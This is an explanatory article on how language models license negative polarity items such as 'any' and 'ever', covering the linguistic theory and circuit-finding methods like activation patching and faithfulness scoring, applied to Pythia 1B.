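# How language models license negative polarity items, and why some syntactic circuits fail

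## What licensing a negative polarity item requires

A negative polarity item (NPI) is a word or phrase that speakers accept only in certain contexts, typically negative ones. The most common English examples are "any" and "ever"; others include "yet", "anymore", "at all" and "lift a finger". Speakers accept "No student has ever left" but reject "∗The student has ever left", where the asterisk is the linguist's mark for a rejected sentence. Linguists have studied this restriction since Edward Klima's work on English negation in the 1960s. It has also become a standard test for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which assign a probability to each possible next word of a text.

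The test is demanding because the rule involves both grammar and meaning. Whether an adverb fits its context depends mostly on meaning, but *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) points out that people react to a misplaced NPI much as they react to broken sentence structure. Children of 11 or 12 still lack an adult's grasp of these words. Since 2025 a few groups have looked inside language models for the parts that implement the rule. What those parts have to compute depends on the exact rule, which linguists have not fully settled.

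### Licensors and scope

The licensor of an NPI is the expression that makes the NPI acceptable. In "No student has ever left", the licensor is "no", and replacing it with "the" makes "ever" unacceptable. Two sentences that differ only in the feature under study form a minimal pair, and most of the evidence about models and NPIs comes from such pairs.

Negation is one licensing context among many. Penka, in *Negative and Positive Polarity Items*, gives a long list that includes "few" and "hardly", "without", verbs such as "doubt", comparatives, if-clauses and questions. For their work on the insides of models, Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, built minimal pairs for eight contexts. The pairs run along these lines, with "any" as a possible next word:

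| Licensing context | Licensor / replacement | Start of the sentence, with the licensor |
|---|---|---|
| Negative determiner | no / the | No guests have liked … |
| Conditional | if / while | The host will sleep if the guest eats … |
| Scope of "only" | only / even | Only the boys have seen … |
| Universal quantifier | all / some | These are all of the students who showed … |
| Embedded question | wonder whether / know that | The senators wonder whether the man has found … |
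| Simple question | has / no auxiliary | Has the actor sold … |
| Superlative | fastest / fast | This is the fastest kid that had liked … |
| "Only" as an adjective | only / upset | They are the only teachers that have … |

"Any" also has a free-choice use, as in "Press any key to start", which needs no licensor. This use can spoil a test, because a sentence meant to be unacceptable may be acceptable on a free-choice reading. Güven and colleagues ran into ambiguities of this kind. Reviewers who audited a sample of their English pairs flagged 30% as lacking the intended contrast, and the team corrected or discarded the faulty items.

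A licensor somewhere earlier in the sentence is not enough. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, use this example:

"∗The managers that respected no guard have had any luck."

The part of a sentence that a licensor acts on is its scope, and the NPI must be within it. In "No managers that respected the guard have had any luck", "no" belongs to the subject of the whole sentence, so its scope includes "have had any luck". Speakers reject "The managers that respected no guard have had any luck", even though "no" comes before "any", because "no guard" is inside a relative clause describing the managers and the scope of "no" ends with that clause.

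The usual structural test for this is c-command. A sentence can be drawn as a tree of phrases inside larger phrases, and a phrase c-commands whatever else lies inside the smallest larger phrase that contains it. For "no managers that respected the guard", that larger phrase is the whole sentence, so the subject c-commands "any luck". For "no guard", it is only "respected no guard", which doesn't include "any luck". A "no" like this second one, which could license an NPI but whose scope does not reach it, is called a distractor. Hu and colleagues construct four sentences, with "no" on the subject, in the relative clause, in both places, or in neither. Only the two with "no" on the subject are acceptable, so the distractor should make no difference.

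The distance between a licensor and a polarity item should not matter either. In one of Güven and colleagues' examples, "No woman who struggles with the condition of lactose intolerance ever drinks milk", nine words separate "no" from "ever" and the sentence is acceptable. A licensor can also work across some clause boundaries. Penka's "I didn't claim that Mary stole anything" is acceptable because the scope of a negated verb extends into its complement clause. But a licensor inside a relative clause cannot license an item in the main clause.

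The c-command requirement also has exceptions. English speakers accept "A doctor who knew anything about acupuncture was not available", where "not" comes after the NPI and does not c-command it in the surface structure. A model that processes text from left to right must assign "anything" a probability before it reaches "not", so the best it can do is leave the word some probability in case a licensor follows. Experiments on models avoid this problem by putting the licensor first.

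### What the licensing contexts have in common

In the 1970s, Gilles Fauconnier and William Ladusaw proposed that words as varied as "no", "if", "few", "doubt" and "without" share a logical property called downward entailment. In a downward entailing context, a claim about a set implies the same claim about its subsets. For example, those who run fast are a subset of those who run, and "No student ran" implies "No student ran fast". The position after "no student" is therefore downward entailing, and "No student ever ran" is acceptable. "A student ran" does not imply "A student ran fast"; the implication goes from the subset to the larger set, and "∗A student ever ran" is unacceptable. Formally, a function f is downward entailing if f(y) ⇒ f(x) whenever x ⇒ y, where ⇒ means "entails".

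The best evidence for the theory is "every", which is not a negative word. "Everyone who owns a dog has to pay a fee" implies that everyone who owns a terrier has to pay. "Everyone who wants to join has to own a dog" does not imply that they have to own a terrier. So the first slot of "every" is downward entailing and the second is not. NPIs follow the same pattern. "Everyone who answered any question correctly passed the test" is grammatical, but "∗Everyone who passed the test answered any question correctly" is not. A list of licensing words would not capture this difference, because "every" licenses NPIs in only one of its slots.

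"Only" is a harder case. "Only Sam ate anything" is acceptable, but "Only Sam ate a vegetable" does not seem to imply "Only Sam ate spinach", because Sam may have eaten carrots. In 1999, Kai von Fintel addressed this by splitting the meaning of "only" in two. The sentence asserts that nobody other than Sam ate a vegetable, and it presupposes (takes for granted) that Sam did. The assertion is downward entailing, because if nobody else ate a vegetable, nobody else ate spinach. The second sentence also presupposes that Sam ate spinach, which does not follow from the first, but the inference is valid if we grant that presupposition. Linguists call this weaker relation Strawson entailment, and on von Fintel's account, licensing depends on it. Critics reply that this condition is too permissive, since it predicts that "∗It was John who talked to anybody" should be acceptable.

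Setting presuppositions aside does not help with every case. Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020), in *Introduction to Semantics*, list "exactly n" and questions, alongside "only", as problems for downward entailment. "Exactly two people ran" does not imply "Exactly two people ran fast", or the reverse, but "Exactly two people have ever seen the Loch Ness monster" is acceptable. Context matters too. Penka gives similar sentences in which "exactly four people" licenses the item and "exactly one hundred people" does not. A question such as "Have you ever been to China?" is not a claim, so it is unclear what it would mean for it to imply anything about subsets.

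Anastasia Giannakidou proposed a broader property. A context is veridical if putting a statement in it still commits the speaker to that statement. For example, "Paul did see a snake" entails that Paul saw a snake. "Did Paul see a snake?" and "If Paul saw a snake" carry no such commitment, so they are nonveridical. Negation is a special case of nonveridicality that entails the opposite of the statement. Giannakidou, in *Polarity Sensitivity as (Non)Veridical Dependency*, treats licensing by negation and by downward entailment as subcases of nonveridicality. This accounts for NPIs in questions. It does less well with "only", because "Only Sam ate a vegetable" commits the speaker to the claim that Sam ate one. The theory also needs an explanation for why "perhaps", which is nonveridical, does not license "ever" in English. Barker (2017), in *Negative Polarity as Scope Marking*, argues that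 the function of NPIs is to mark an indefinite as taking scope inside its licensing context.

Each of these accounts needs extra assumptions to cover all the English data. Strawson downward entailment is still the usual starting point for "any" and "ever".

### Weak and strong items

NPIs also differ in how negative a licensor they require. Zwarts (1998), in *Three Types of Polarity*, observes that "None of the fifteen students lifted a finger" is acceptable but "∗At most eighteen porters will lift a finger" is not, even though "at most" is downward entailing and licenses "ever". He explains the difference by how licensors interact with "or" and "and".

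A function f is anti-additive if f(x or y) ⇔ f(x) and f(y). "No man" is anti-additive, since "No man escaped or got killed" is equivalent to "No man escaped and no man got killed". "At most three students" is not anti-additive, because if two students gave a presentation and two others wrote a paper, at most three did each, but four did one or the other. Plain "not" is anti-additive and also satisfies f(x and y) ⇔ f(x) or f(y), which makes it antimorphic. "No man" doesn't satisfy this second equivalence, because it may be true that no man both escaped and got killed even though some escaped and others got killed.

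Zwarts matches a class of NPI to each level. Weak items such as "ever" need only a downward entailing licensor, strong items such as "lift a finger" need an anti-additive one, and superstrong items such as "one bit" need an antimorphic one. So "The men didn't like the performance one bit" is grammatical, but "No politician liked the performance one bit" is not. For the difference between weak and strong items, Gajewski (2011) instead proposes that weak items depend only on what a licensor asserts, while strong items are sensitive to everything it conveys, including what it presupposes or suggests. For example, "Few students failed" suggests that some did, and this positive suggestion is enough to rule out a strong item.

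Hoeksema (2012), in *On the Natural History of Negative Polarity Items*, adds a superweak class for items that need only a nonveridical context, and finds that the distribution of individual NPIs still varies in ways the hierarchy does not predict. This variation limits which items researchers can use to study the internals of models. Kumon and Yanaka test only "any" and "ever", because no other items are acceptable in all eight of their contexts. Their results are therefore evidence about weak items, and a model might well handle "lift a finger" differently.

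### What a model has to do

*Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (Weber et al., 2021) says that a learner must grasp, among other things, that certain expressions allow NPIs and that these expressions must stand in a certain structural relation to the NPI. A model that predicts text word by word must first recognise the licensor, which is a different task for "if" or a question than for a negative word. It must then determine the licensor's scope, carry the result to the position just before the NPI, perhaps many words later, and raise the NPI's probability there. An error at any of these steps produces the same symptom, a misjudged sentence.

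Language models output probabilities, so researchers have to define what counts as a judgement. Güven and colleagues compare whole sentences, counting the model as right about a minimal pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, look at a single position instead. After "The customer that the managers liked has", a model should prefer "never" to "ever". If the sentence starts with "No customer", "ever" becomes acceptable. Kumon and Yanaka compare the same word across two sentences, measuring how much more probable "any" is after the licensor than after its replacement. They avoid comparing "any" with "some" because whether a context licenses "any" has little to do with which ordinary word could replace it.

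All twelve multilingual models that Güven and colleagues tested scored above 98% on the English pairs by the whole-sentence measure. A model that considered only runs of five words scored 62.3%, so local word patterns do not explain most of the success. Across the benchmark's 33 languages, every model's accuracy fell as the licensor moved further from the NPI, though less so in larger models. The English set has only 212 pairs, and the benchmark omits conditionals and comparatives because they do not suit its method. Even so, these models clearly have some mechanism for licensing NPIs, so it is worth looking for.

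### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose one of them must predict the next word after "No customer that the managers liked has".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, each of the seven words counts as one token. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which at this stage encodes little beyond the identity of the word. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at a single position. Each component adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. The input to any component is therefore the sum of what came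 before it, so Hanna and colleagues can treat the whole model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and edges running from earlier components to later ones.

After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at "has" into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

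logit("ever") − logit("never") = log [p("ever") / p("never")]

A difference of 2 thus makes "ever" about 7.4 times as probable as "never".

The vector at "has" initially contains no information about "No", which is six positions earlier. MLP blocks cannot move that information because they work on one position at a time. An attention head has to move it, either directly or through an intermediate word such as "customer". MLP blocks may prepare the signal at "No" before it moves, and others may use it to raise the logit for "ever" after it arrives. The architecture permits many such routes, and only experiments can establish which one a given model uses.

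Scope makes the task harder than copying. "Ever" can follow "No customer that the managers liked has" but not "The customer that no managers liked has", even though the negative word is closer to "has" in the second sentence. An attention head that copied only the presence of a negative word would make "ever" more likely in both. To get both right, the model has to treat "no" on the main subject differently from "no" in the relative clause, either before the signal moves to "has" or as it moves.

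### Three things called failure

In this field "failure" can mean a wrong judgement, an unfaithful circuit or a non-transferring circuit, and these are failures of different things.

The model itself makes an error if, for example, it assigns a high probability to "any" after "The managers that respected no guard have had". Futrell and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, found this type of error in two recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A "no" inside a relative clause significantly raised the probability the networks assigned to a later "any" or "ever", when it should have had no effect.

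A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is supposed to suffice for a model's behaviour on one task. If a circuit is unfaithful, the researchers' explanation is wrong, but the model may still be right. For example, a model might correctly favour "ever" after "No customer that the managers liked has". If that preference disappears when researchers corrupt everything outside their proposed circuit, the circuit has left out something the preference depends on.

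A non-transferring circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on the inputs used to find it but fails on others. For example, a circuit found on sentences with "no" might not work on sentences with "if". Kumon and Yanaka's results give some reason to expect this. In Pythia 1B, the attention and MLP components with the largest effect at the last token differed between conditionals and superlatives. This makes poor transfer likely but does not demonstrate it, because they measured components one at a time and did not move a whole circuit from one context to another.

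## How a circuit is found and tested

To find a circuit, researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one feature and look for the components that carry the difference to the output. They then test the circuit by corrupting everything outside it. One pair from the licensing task of Hanna and colleagues is enough to show the whole procedure:

- Clean input: "The customer that the managers liked has"
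- Corrupted input: "No customer that the managers liked has"

The labels just mark the roles of the two sentences. Both are good English, but only the "corrupted" one licenses an NPI.

### The metric

Replacing "The" with "No" should shrink or reverse the model's preference for "never" over "ever". A single number captures this preference:

m = logit("never") − logit("ever")

Suppose m is 3.0 on the clean input and −2.0 on the corrupted one. "Never" is then about 20 times as probable as "ever" on the clean input, and "ever" is about 7.4 times as probable as "never" on the corrupted one. Changing "The" to "No" shifts m by 5.0, and the circuit should account for that shift.

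Searching for a circuit only makes sense if the model can do the task. Hanna and colleagues studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Each model gave the right word the higher probability in at least 98% of the licensing items.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favors the logit difference over other metrics. The logits are a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so a component can add a fixed amount to a logit, while its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 to a word's logit raises its probability to 88% if it started at 50%, but only to 0.7% if it started at 0.1%. The logit difference also cancels out effects that are equal for both words. A head that makes all adverbs more likely after "has" raises both logits equally and leaves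 m unchanged.

Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give an example from GPT-2 small, an early, much-studied model. The model had to continue sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". After corruption, the right name's probability averaged only 0.03, so no component could lower that average by more than 0.03. Measuring probability failed to reveal one head known to push against the right name, but measuring the logit difference revealed it.

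### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. It takes three runs for the customer sentences. The first run uses the clean input and gives m = 3.0. The second uses the corrupted input and gives m = −2.0, and the researchers store all its activations. In the third, they run the clean input again but replace the output of one attention head at "has" with the stored output, then let the later layers compute as usual. If m drops to 1.5, the head's effect is −1.5, or 30% of the gap between the first two runs. They then repeat the third run for the next component.

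Patching the residual stream at each word and layer can also show roughly where the information about "No" is at each layer as it moves to "has".

Patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Both customer sentences have a singular subject and a relative clause, so patching a component that handles these the same way in both runs has no effect. In the corrupted sentence, "no" belongs to the main subject, so a head that copied any earlier negative word to "has" would look just as important as one that respected scope. To tell them apart, researchers need a second pair, such as "The customer that the managers liked has" and "The customer that no managers liked has". Patching a head that respects scope should leave m unchanged for this pair.

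The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose a model makes "ever" more likely only if two heads both carry a licensing signal. Inserting one head's output from the "No" run into the "The" run then has no effect, because the other head still carries no signal. Patching from the "The" run into the "No" run removes one of the two signals, so "ever" loses its boost. If either head alone is enough, the results flip: inserting one signal makes "ever" more likely, and removing one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same logic to argue that inserting a signal tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while removing it tests whether it is necessary. They also warn about backup heads, which become active when researchers disable another head. In one case the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head appeared less than a third as important as it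 was.

Setting a component's output to zero is a cruder way to disable it. Activations are rarely zero, so Hanna and colleagues point out that a drop in performance may only mean that the model has received values it never normally encounters. Adding random noise to the key words carries a similar risk. Zhang and Nanda looked at heads in GPT-2 small that normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with their roles exchanged, while noise made the heads split their attention between the names, 26% to 21%. "The" and "No" make a good swap because they are single common words and both sentences are ordinary English.

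### Scoring every connection at once

A circuit consists of components and the connections, or edges, between them. To patch the edge from a component u to a later component v, researchers replace u's contribution to v's input and leave u's contributions to all other components unchanged. The resulting change in m is the edge's indirect effect (IE).

Measuring every IE this way is slow. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, each of which needs its own run for every pair of sentences. Edge attribution patching estimates all of them together:

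IE(u, v) ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∇m

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs. The gradient ∇m, measured on the clean input, lists how fast the metric changes as each number in v's input changes. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products.

For example, suppose the vectors had only two entries instead of thousands. If z_u = (1.0, 0.2) and z′_u = (0.4, 1.2), the difference is (−0.6, 1.0). With a gradient of (0.5, −0.9), the estimate is (−0.6 × 0.5) + (1.0 × −0.9) = −1.2. Corrupting this edge should lower the metric by about 1.2, so the edge supports the preference for "never". Estimating the effect of every edge takes only two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients.

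The formula assumes that the metric changes along a straight line as the activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value. This assumption fails badly when the metric is flat at the clean value. Suppose an edge's activation is a single number x, equal to 0 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one, and the metric is m = 3 − 5x². Corrupting the edge moves m from 3 to −2, which is the whole gap. But the slope at x = 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero and the edge drops out of the ranking.

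Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. Instead of one gradient, they average the gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input:

IE(u, v) ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · (average of ∇m over the points)

With five steps, the points in the toy example are x = 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The slopes are −8, −6, −4, −2 and 0, which average −4, so the estimate is now −4. The true effect is −5, and more steps would bring the estimate closer. In a real model, the intermediate points are blends of the two inputs' word vectors. Only the first word differs in the customer pair, so the model runs on a series of vectors between those for "No" and "The", which don't correspond to any actual word.

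The improvement is clearest for subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, circuits found by the single-gradient method completely failed to reproduce the model's agreement behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. The method had missed an essential edge from the word vectors to the first MLP block, which integrated gradients found. Five steps were enough, and three would probably have been. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the single-gradient error to curvature of the kind in the toy example. The improved scores are still estimates, and their errors can be large. On the task of completing a sentence with "Mary", circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%. None of the six tasks in this comparison was NPI licensing, so the accuracy of the estimates for licensing is less certain.

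### From scores to a circuit

Hanna and colleagues scored every edge with integrated gradients, using 500 examples per task, and ranked the edges by the absolute value of their estimated indirect effect. For the circuit, they kept the fewest top-ranked edges needed to recover at least 85% of the model's performance. This cutoff leaves out many edges that each contribute very little.

Ranking edges by the absolute size of their IE keeps those that work against the model's preference. Suppose one edge in the customer example has an IE of −1.2 and another has an IE of +0.8. Corrupting the second edge strengthens the preference for "never", so the edge normally weakens it. A circuit without that edge would perform better on the task but be a worse description of how the model works.

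A plain ranking can also produce broken paths. A head might have a high-scoring edge to the logits while none of the edges into it are selected. All its input would then come from the corrupted run, so including it would achieve nothing. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reduces this problem with a greedy search that starts from the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge into a component already in the circuit. This gives every added component a path to the output. A component may still lack a path from the input, so a final step prunes any component with no incoming or no outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, this search gave more faithful circuits than taking the top-ranked edges.

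Each score measures the effect of changing one edge while the rest of the model stays intact. A circuit has to work when thousands of edges change together, and edges can interact, so even exact scores would not guarantee a good circuit. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) states this limit for its own estimates. The circuit as a whole therefore needs a separate test.

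### Faithfulness

For this test, researchers run the model on the clean input but replace what travels along every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. The input to each component v is then:

input to v = sum of z_u over edges in the circuit + sum of z′_u over edges outside it

Here z_u is u's output during this mixed run, so it may differ from its value in the clean run if some of u's input is corrupted. If the circuit includes every edge, the model behaves as it does on "The customer that the managers liked has", and if it includes none, the model behaves as it does on "No customer that the managers liked has". A circuit usually contains no more than 5% of the model, so nearly all the signals in the test come from the sentence with "No". If the model still prefers "never", the few clean edges must carry the information that determines this preference.

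Let m_C be the metric in this mixed run, m its value for the whole model on the clean input, and m_0 its value on the corrupted input. Normalised faithfulness is:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

With m = 3.0, m_0 = −2.0 and m_C = 2.25, F = (2.25 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 4.25 / 5.0 = 0.85, so this circuit just meets the 85% threshold. The formula subtracts m_0 because a fully corrupted model starts at −2.0, not zero. Without that correction, the ratio would be 2.25 / 3.0 = 0.75. In the mixed run, "never" is still about 9.5 times as probable as "ever", compared with 20 times in the whole model.

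An F of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the corrupted model. A value between 0 and 1 means that the circuit is missing edges that help produce the behaviour, and a negative value means that the metric is even further from the clean result than under full corruption. If m_C were 3.5, F would be 1.1. The circuit would favour "never" more strongly than the model does, which suggests that it omits edges that normally weaken that effect.

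An F of 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the helpful edges in a model add 8 to the metric and the harmful ones subtract 3, for a total of 5. A circuit with helpful edges worth 5 and no harmful ones scores exactly 1, even though it misses more than a third of the helpful effect and all of the harmful effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call the problem of harmful components unsolved. One option is to compare the model's whole output distribution with and without the patch, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalises deviations in either direction, but it also picks up changes unrelated to licensing.

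The 85% threshold is a convention. To avoid depending on one circuit size, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, computes F at many sizes and summarises the curve in two ways. The area under the curve rewards circuits that perform well, and the area between the curve and 1 penalises circuits that differ from the model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) warns that the second measure can penalise a method for correctly including harmful edges, because those edges lower F. Researchers can also run a circuit on a different task's sentences to measure its cross-task faithfulness.

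### A score for one word in two contexts

Kumon and Yanaka patch single components and score the effect on one word across two inputs. Let b be an input that licenses the NPI, such as "No guests have liked", let s be the matching input without a licensor, "The guests have liked", and let y be "any". The score is:

log [ p(y|b) / p(y|s) × p_patch(y|s,b) / p_patch(y|b,s) ]

In p_patch(y|b,s), the model runs on b with one component's activation taken from s. In p_patch(y|s,b), it runs on s with the activation taken from b. Suppose the four probabilities are as follows:

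| Input | Source of the component's activation | Probability of "any" |
|---|---|---|
| No guests have liked | the same input | 0.08 |
| The guests have liked | the same input | 0.01 |
| No guests have liked | The guests have liked | 0.05 |
| The guests have liked | No guests have liked | 0.03 |

The score is ln (0.08/0.01 × 0.03/0.05) = ln 4.8 = 1.57, which is easier to interpret as the sum of two effects. Removing the component's licensing signal lowers the probability of "any" from 0.08 to 0.05, which contributes ln 1.6 = 0.47. Adding the signal to the unlicensed sentence raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.03, which contributes ln 3 = 1.10. Because the score combines both directions of patching, it doesn't show which one had the larger effect.

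A component with no effect leaves the probability of "any" at 0.08 in the licensed sentence and 0.01 in the unlicensed one, and scores ln 1 = 0. A component that carries the whole effect swaps the two probabilities and scores the maximum, ln (8 × 8) = 2 ln 8 = 4.16. The component in the table therefore scores about 38% of the maximum.

This maximum depends on how strongly the context licenses the NPI. If a conditional only raised the probability of "any" from 0.01 to 0.02, a component responsible for the entire effect would score 2 ln 2 = 1.39. The component in the table scores 1.57, though it is responsible for well under half of a stronger effect. A low score can therefore mean that the component matters little or that the context makes little difference to "any". Dividing by 2 ln [p(y|b)/p(y|s)] would turn the score into a share, much as F does for circuits, but the published definition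 does not include this step. Comparing components within one context is safer. If one head scores highest for conditionals and another for superlatives, the difference in licensing strength between the two contexts does not explain why the top head changes.

The score is a modified version of one from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), which compares two words after the same input. For agreement, "The author near the senators" takes "is" and "The authors near the senators" takes "are", so each word is right in one sentence and wrong in the other. Kumon and Yanaka show that, for pairs like these, the two scores give the same total when researchers run every pair in both directions. Licensing lacks this symmetry because a sentence without a licensor does not require any particular word.

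### Which words to compare

Both ways of measuring a licensor's effect have a weakness that affects what we can learn from a circuit. In the metric for the customer sentences, the weakness is the use of "never". A sentence can begin "No customer that the managers liked has never", but the two negatives would mean that every such customer has done the thing in question, and writers seldom put it that way. Changing "The" to "No" therefore makes "ever" more likely because "no" licenses it, but it also makes "never" less likely because a second negative is unusual, which is not an effect of licensing.

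Some invented probabilities show how much this could matter:

| Input | p("never") | p("ever") | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer that the managers liked has | 0.37 | 0.018 | 3.0 |
| No customer that the managers liked has | 0.018 | 0.135 | −2.0 |

On a logarithmic scale, "never" falls by 3 and "ever" rises by 2, so 60% of the gap comes from the model avoiding double negation. A circuit that restored "never" to its clean probability but left "ever" at its corrupted one would have m_C = 1.0 and F = 0.6, even though no part of it handled licensing. If "never" accounted for 85% of the gap, such a circuit would pass the usual threshold.

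Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each word separately to see which one drives a difference, and that would expose a circuit like this. Another check is to use a licensor that is not a negative word, such as "only". "Only the customer that the managers liked has never" contains a single "never" and is normal, so avoiding double negation could not explain a rise in "ever" relative to "never".

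Comparing "any" with "some" has a different problem, because "some" tends to avoid the scope of negation. "No guests have liked some dishes" mostly means that there are certain dishes no guests have liked. In a question such as "Has the actor sold some paintings?", "some" is natural. Negation therefore tends to make "some" less likely, while a question doesn't necessarily, so the difference between the two words' scores could vary across contexts even if each context boosted "any" equally. Circuits for negation and for questions might then look different because of how the model handles "some".

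Measuring "any" alone avoids both problems but loses the control that a second word provides. For example, Kumon and Yanaka's data pairs simple questions such as "Has the actor sold" with versions that lack "has". If the question form makes an object more likely to come next, the probabilities of "any", "some" and "the" could all rise together. A component that causes this rise would then seem to be involved in licensing if only "any" were measured, whereas the rise would largely cancel out in the difference between "any" and "the".

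No single contrast isolates licensing, so finding a component under several contrasts is better evidence than a high score under one. Zhang and Nanda found that changing the metric or the type of corruption changed which heads they detected, even in the same model on the same task. It also helps to confirm that a metric tracks the behaviour of interest before searching for a circuit. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) did this for anchoring, the pull of an earlier value on a model's answer. For licensing, this would mean checking that the metric changes when a licensor takes scope over the NPI, but not when "no" is only a distractor.

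## How the licensor's signal reaches the polarity item

Kumon and Yanaka published the most detailed map so far of NPI licensing inside a language model. They patched the components of Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers with eight attention heads each, on sentences from eight licensing contexts. In outline, the signal starts at the licensor, attention heads copy it to the last word before the NPI, and later MLP blocks use it there to make "any" or "ever" more probable. The details vary between contexts, and some of the steps are still guesses.

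### The test sentences

Kumon and Yanaka generated their sentences from templates, using a 4,275-word vocabulary taken from BLiMP, an earlier set of English minimal pairs. The table shows the part of each published example that the signal has to travel through, from the licensor to the last word of the input.

| Licensing context | From the licensor to the last word | Words in between |
|---|---|---|
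| Conditional | if the guest eats | 2 |
| Negative determiner | No patient have liked | 2 |
| Scope of "only" | Only the boys have | 2 |
| Universal quantifier | all of the students who showed | 4 |
| Embedded question | (wonder) whether the man has found | 3 |
| Simple question | Has the actor sold | 2 |
| Superlative | fastest kid that had liked | 3 |
| "Only" as an adjective | only teachers that makes | 2 |

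These are short distances, so the results may not hold for a licensor nine or ten words back. Two of the examples also contain agreement errors ("patient have", "teachers that makes"). Each error appears in both members of its pair, so it can't explain the difference between them, but the model was sometimes processing slightly ungrammatical English.

Each context has two templates with separate vocabularies, and each template supplies 50 test pairs. Counting every pair in both directions gives 200 examples per context. For licensing, the log-odds score uses only the direction where the expected word is an NPI ("any" or "ever"), which leaves 100 examples.

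### The route in Pythia 1B

When the two prompts are "No guests have liked" and "The guests have liked", patching the residual stream at the first word, before the first layer, swaps "No" for "The", so it produces the maximum score. Patching the last token after the final layer also produces the maximum, because that vector alone determines the next word. Both results would hold for any transformer. The experiment is informative about the layers in between, where the signal moves and the score falls at the licensor and rises at the last token.

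MLP blocks in the early layers first process the licensor. When the licensor comes first in the sentence, these blocks have no context from other words, because Pythia processes text from left to right. Its vector for an opening "No" is therefore the same in "No guests have liked" as in "No, thank you". The model can only determine what "no" applies to at a later position.

Attention heads then carry the signal to the last token, where MLP blocks in later layers process it before the model predicts the next word. Kumon and Yanaka describe this sequence explicitly for filler-gap dependencies. They say less about licensing, reporting that similar types of components take part but that their roles differ between contexts. The outline is therefore a reasonable reading of the licensing maps, but it has weaker support than the account of filler-gap dependencies.

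### Where the contexts differ

When "no" comes before the subject, some of the important attention outputs are in earlier layers than in other contexts, and the signal reaches the last token earlier. Conditionals and superlatives differ instead in which attention and MLP blocks score highest at the last token. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that licensing combines syntactic and semantic information, and that the mix depends on the licensor.

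The licensor's position could also explain the early transfer. "No" opens its sentence, while "if" and "fastest" come after several other words. Putting a phrase such as "Last week" before "no" would show whether the early transfer depends on the licensor itself or on its position.

Distance alone is a less likely explanation, because the conditional example has as many words between the licensor and the last token as the "no" example. Kumon and Yanaka also built a control for distance, in which the model must complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The control's map differed from the filler-gap maps, which suggests that the method detects more than the number of words in between.

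The comparison between contexts has some limits:

- The published NPI maps are for Pythia 1B only. Kumon and Yanaka also patched larger Pythia models, two Gemma 3 models, earlier training checkpoints and natural sentences, but they report those results only for filler-gap dependencies.
- They compared the maps by eye. No statistic says how similar two maps are, or how much two maps of the same context would differ by chance. The two templates for each context could supply that baseline: if the two conditional maps differed as much as a conditional map and a superlative map, the contrast would mean little.
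- The NPI maps cover only the licensor and the last token, so they can't show whether the signal stops at a word in between.

High scores for two components also don't show that one feeds the other. Suppose an MLP block at "No" and an attention head at "liked" both score highly. The head might read what the MLP block wrote. Or it might read the original word vector for "No", while the MLP block's output travels through "guests" and a different head. Patching the two components separately could give the same scores in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires patching the edge between the components.

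### Stops between the licensor and the NPI

Arora and colleagues, also using Pythia 1B, looked at the words between the licensor and the polarity item. They compared "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any", with the same sentence beginning with "The", where they expected "some". The model's accuracy was 97% to 100% on four such licensing tasks, two with "any" and two with "ever".

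They found that the signal moves in several hops. It goes from "No" to "that" in early layers, to "has" in middle layers, and to "landed" in later layers, where the model uses it to predict "any". The direct route developed first. At training step 1,000, only the licensor and the main verb had a clear effect. The auxiliary "has" became important by step 2,000, and "that" by step 3,000. All of this happened very early in training, which ran for 143,000 steps.

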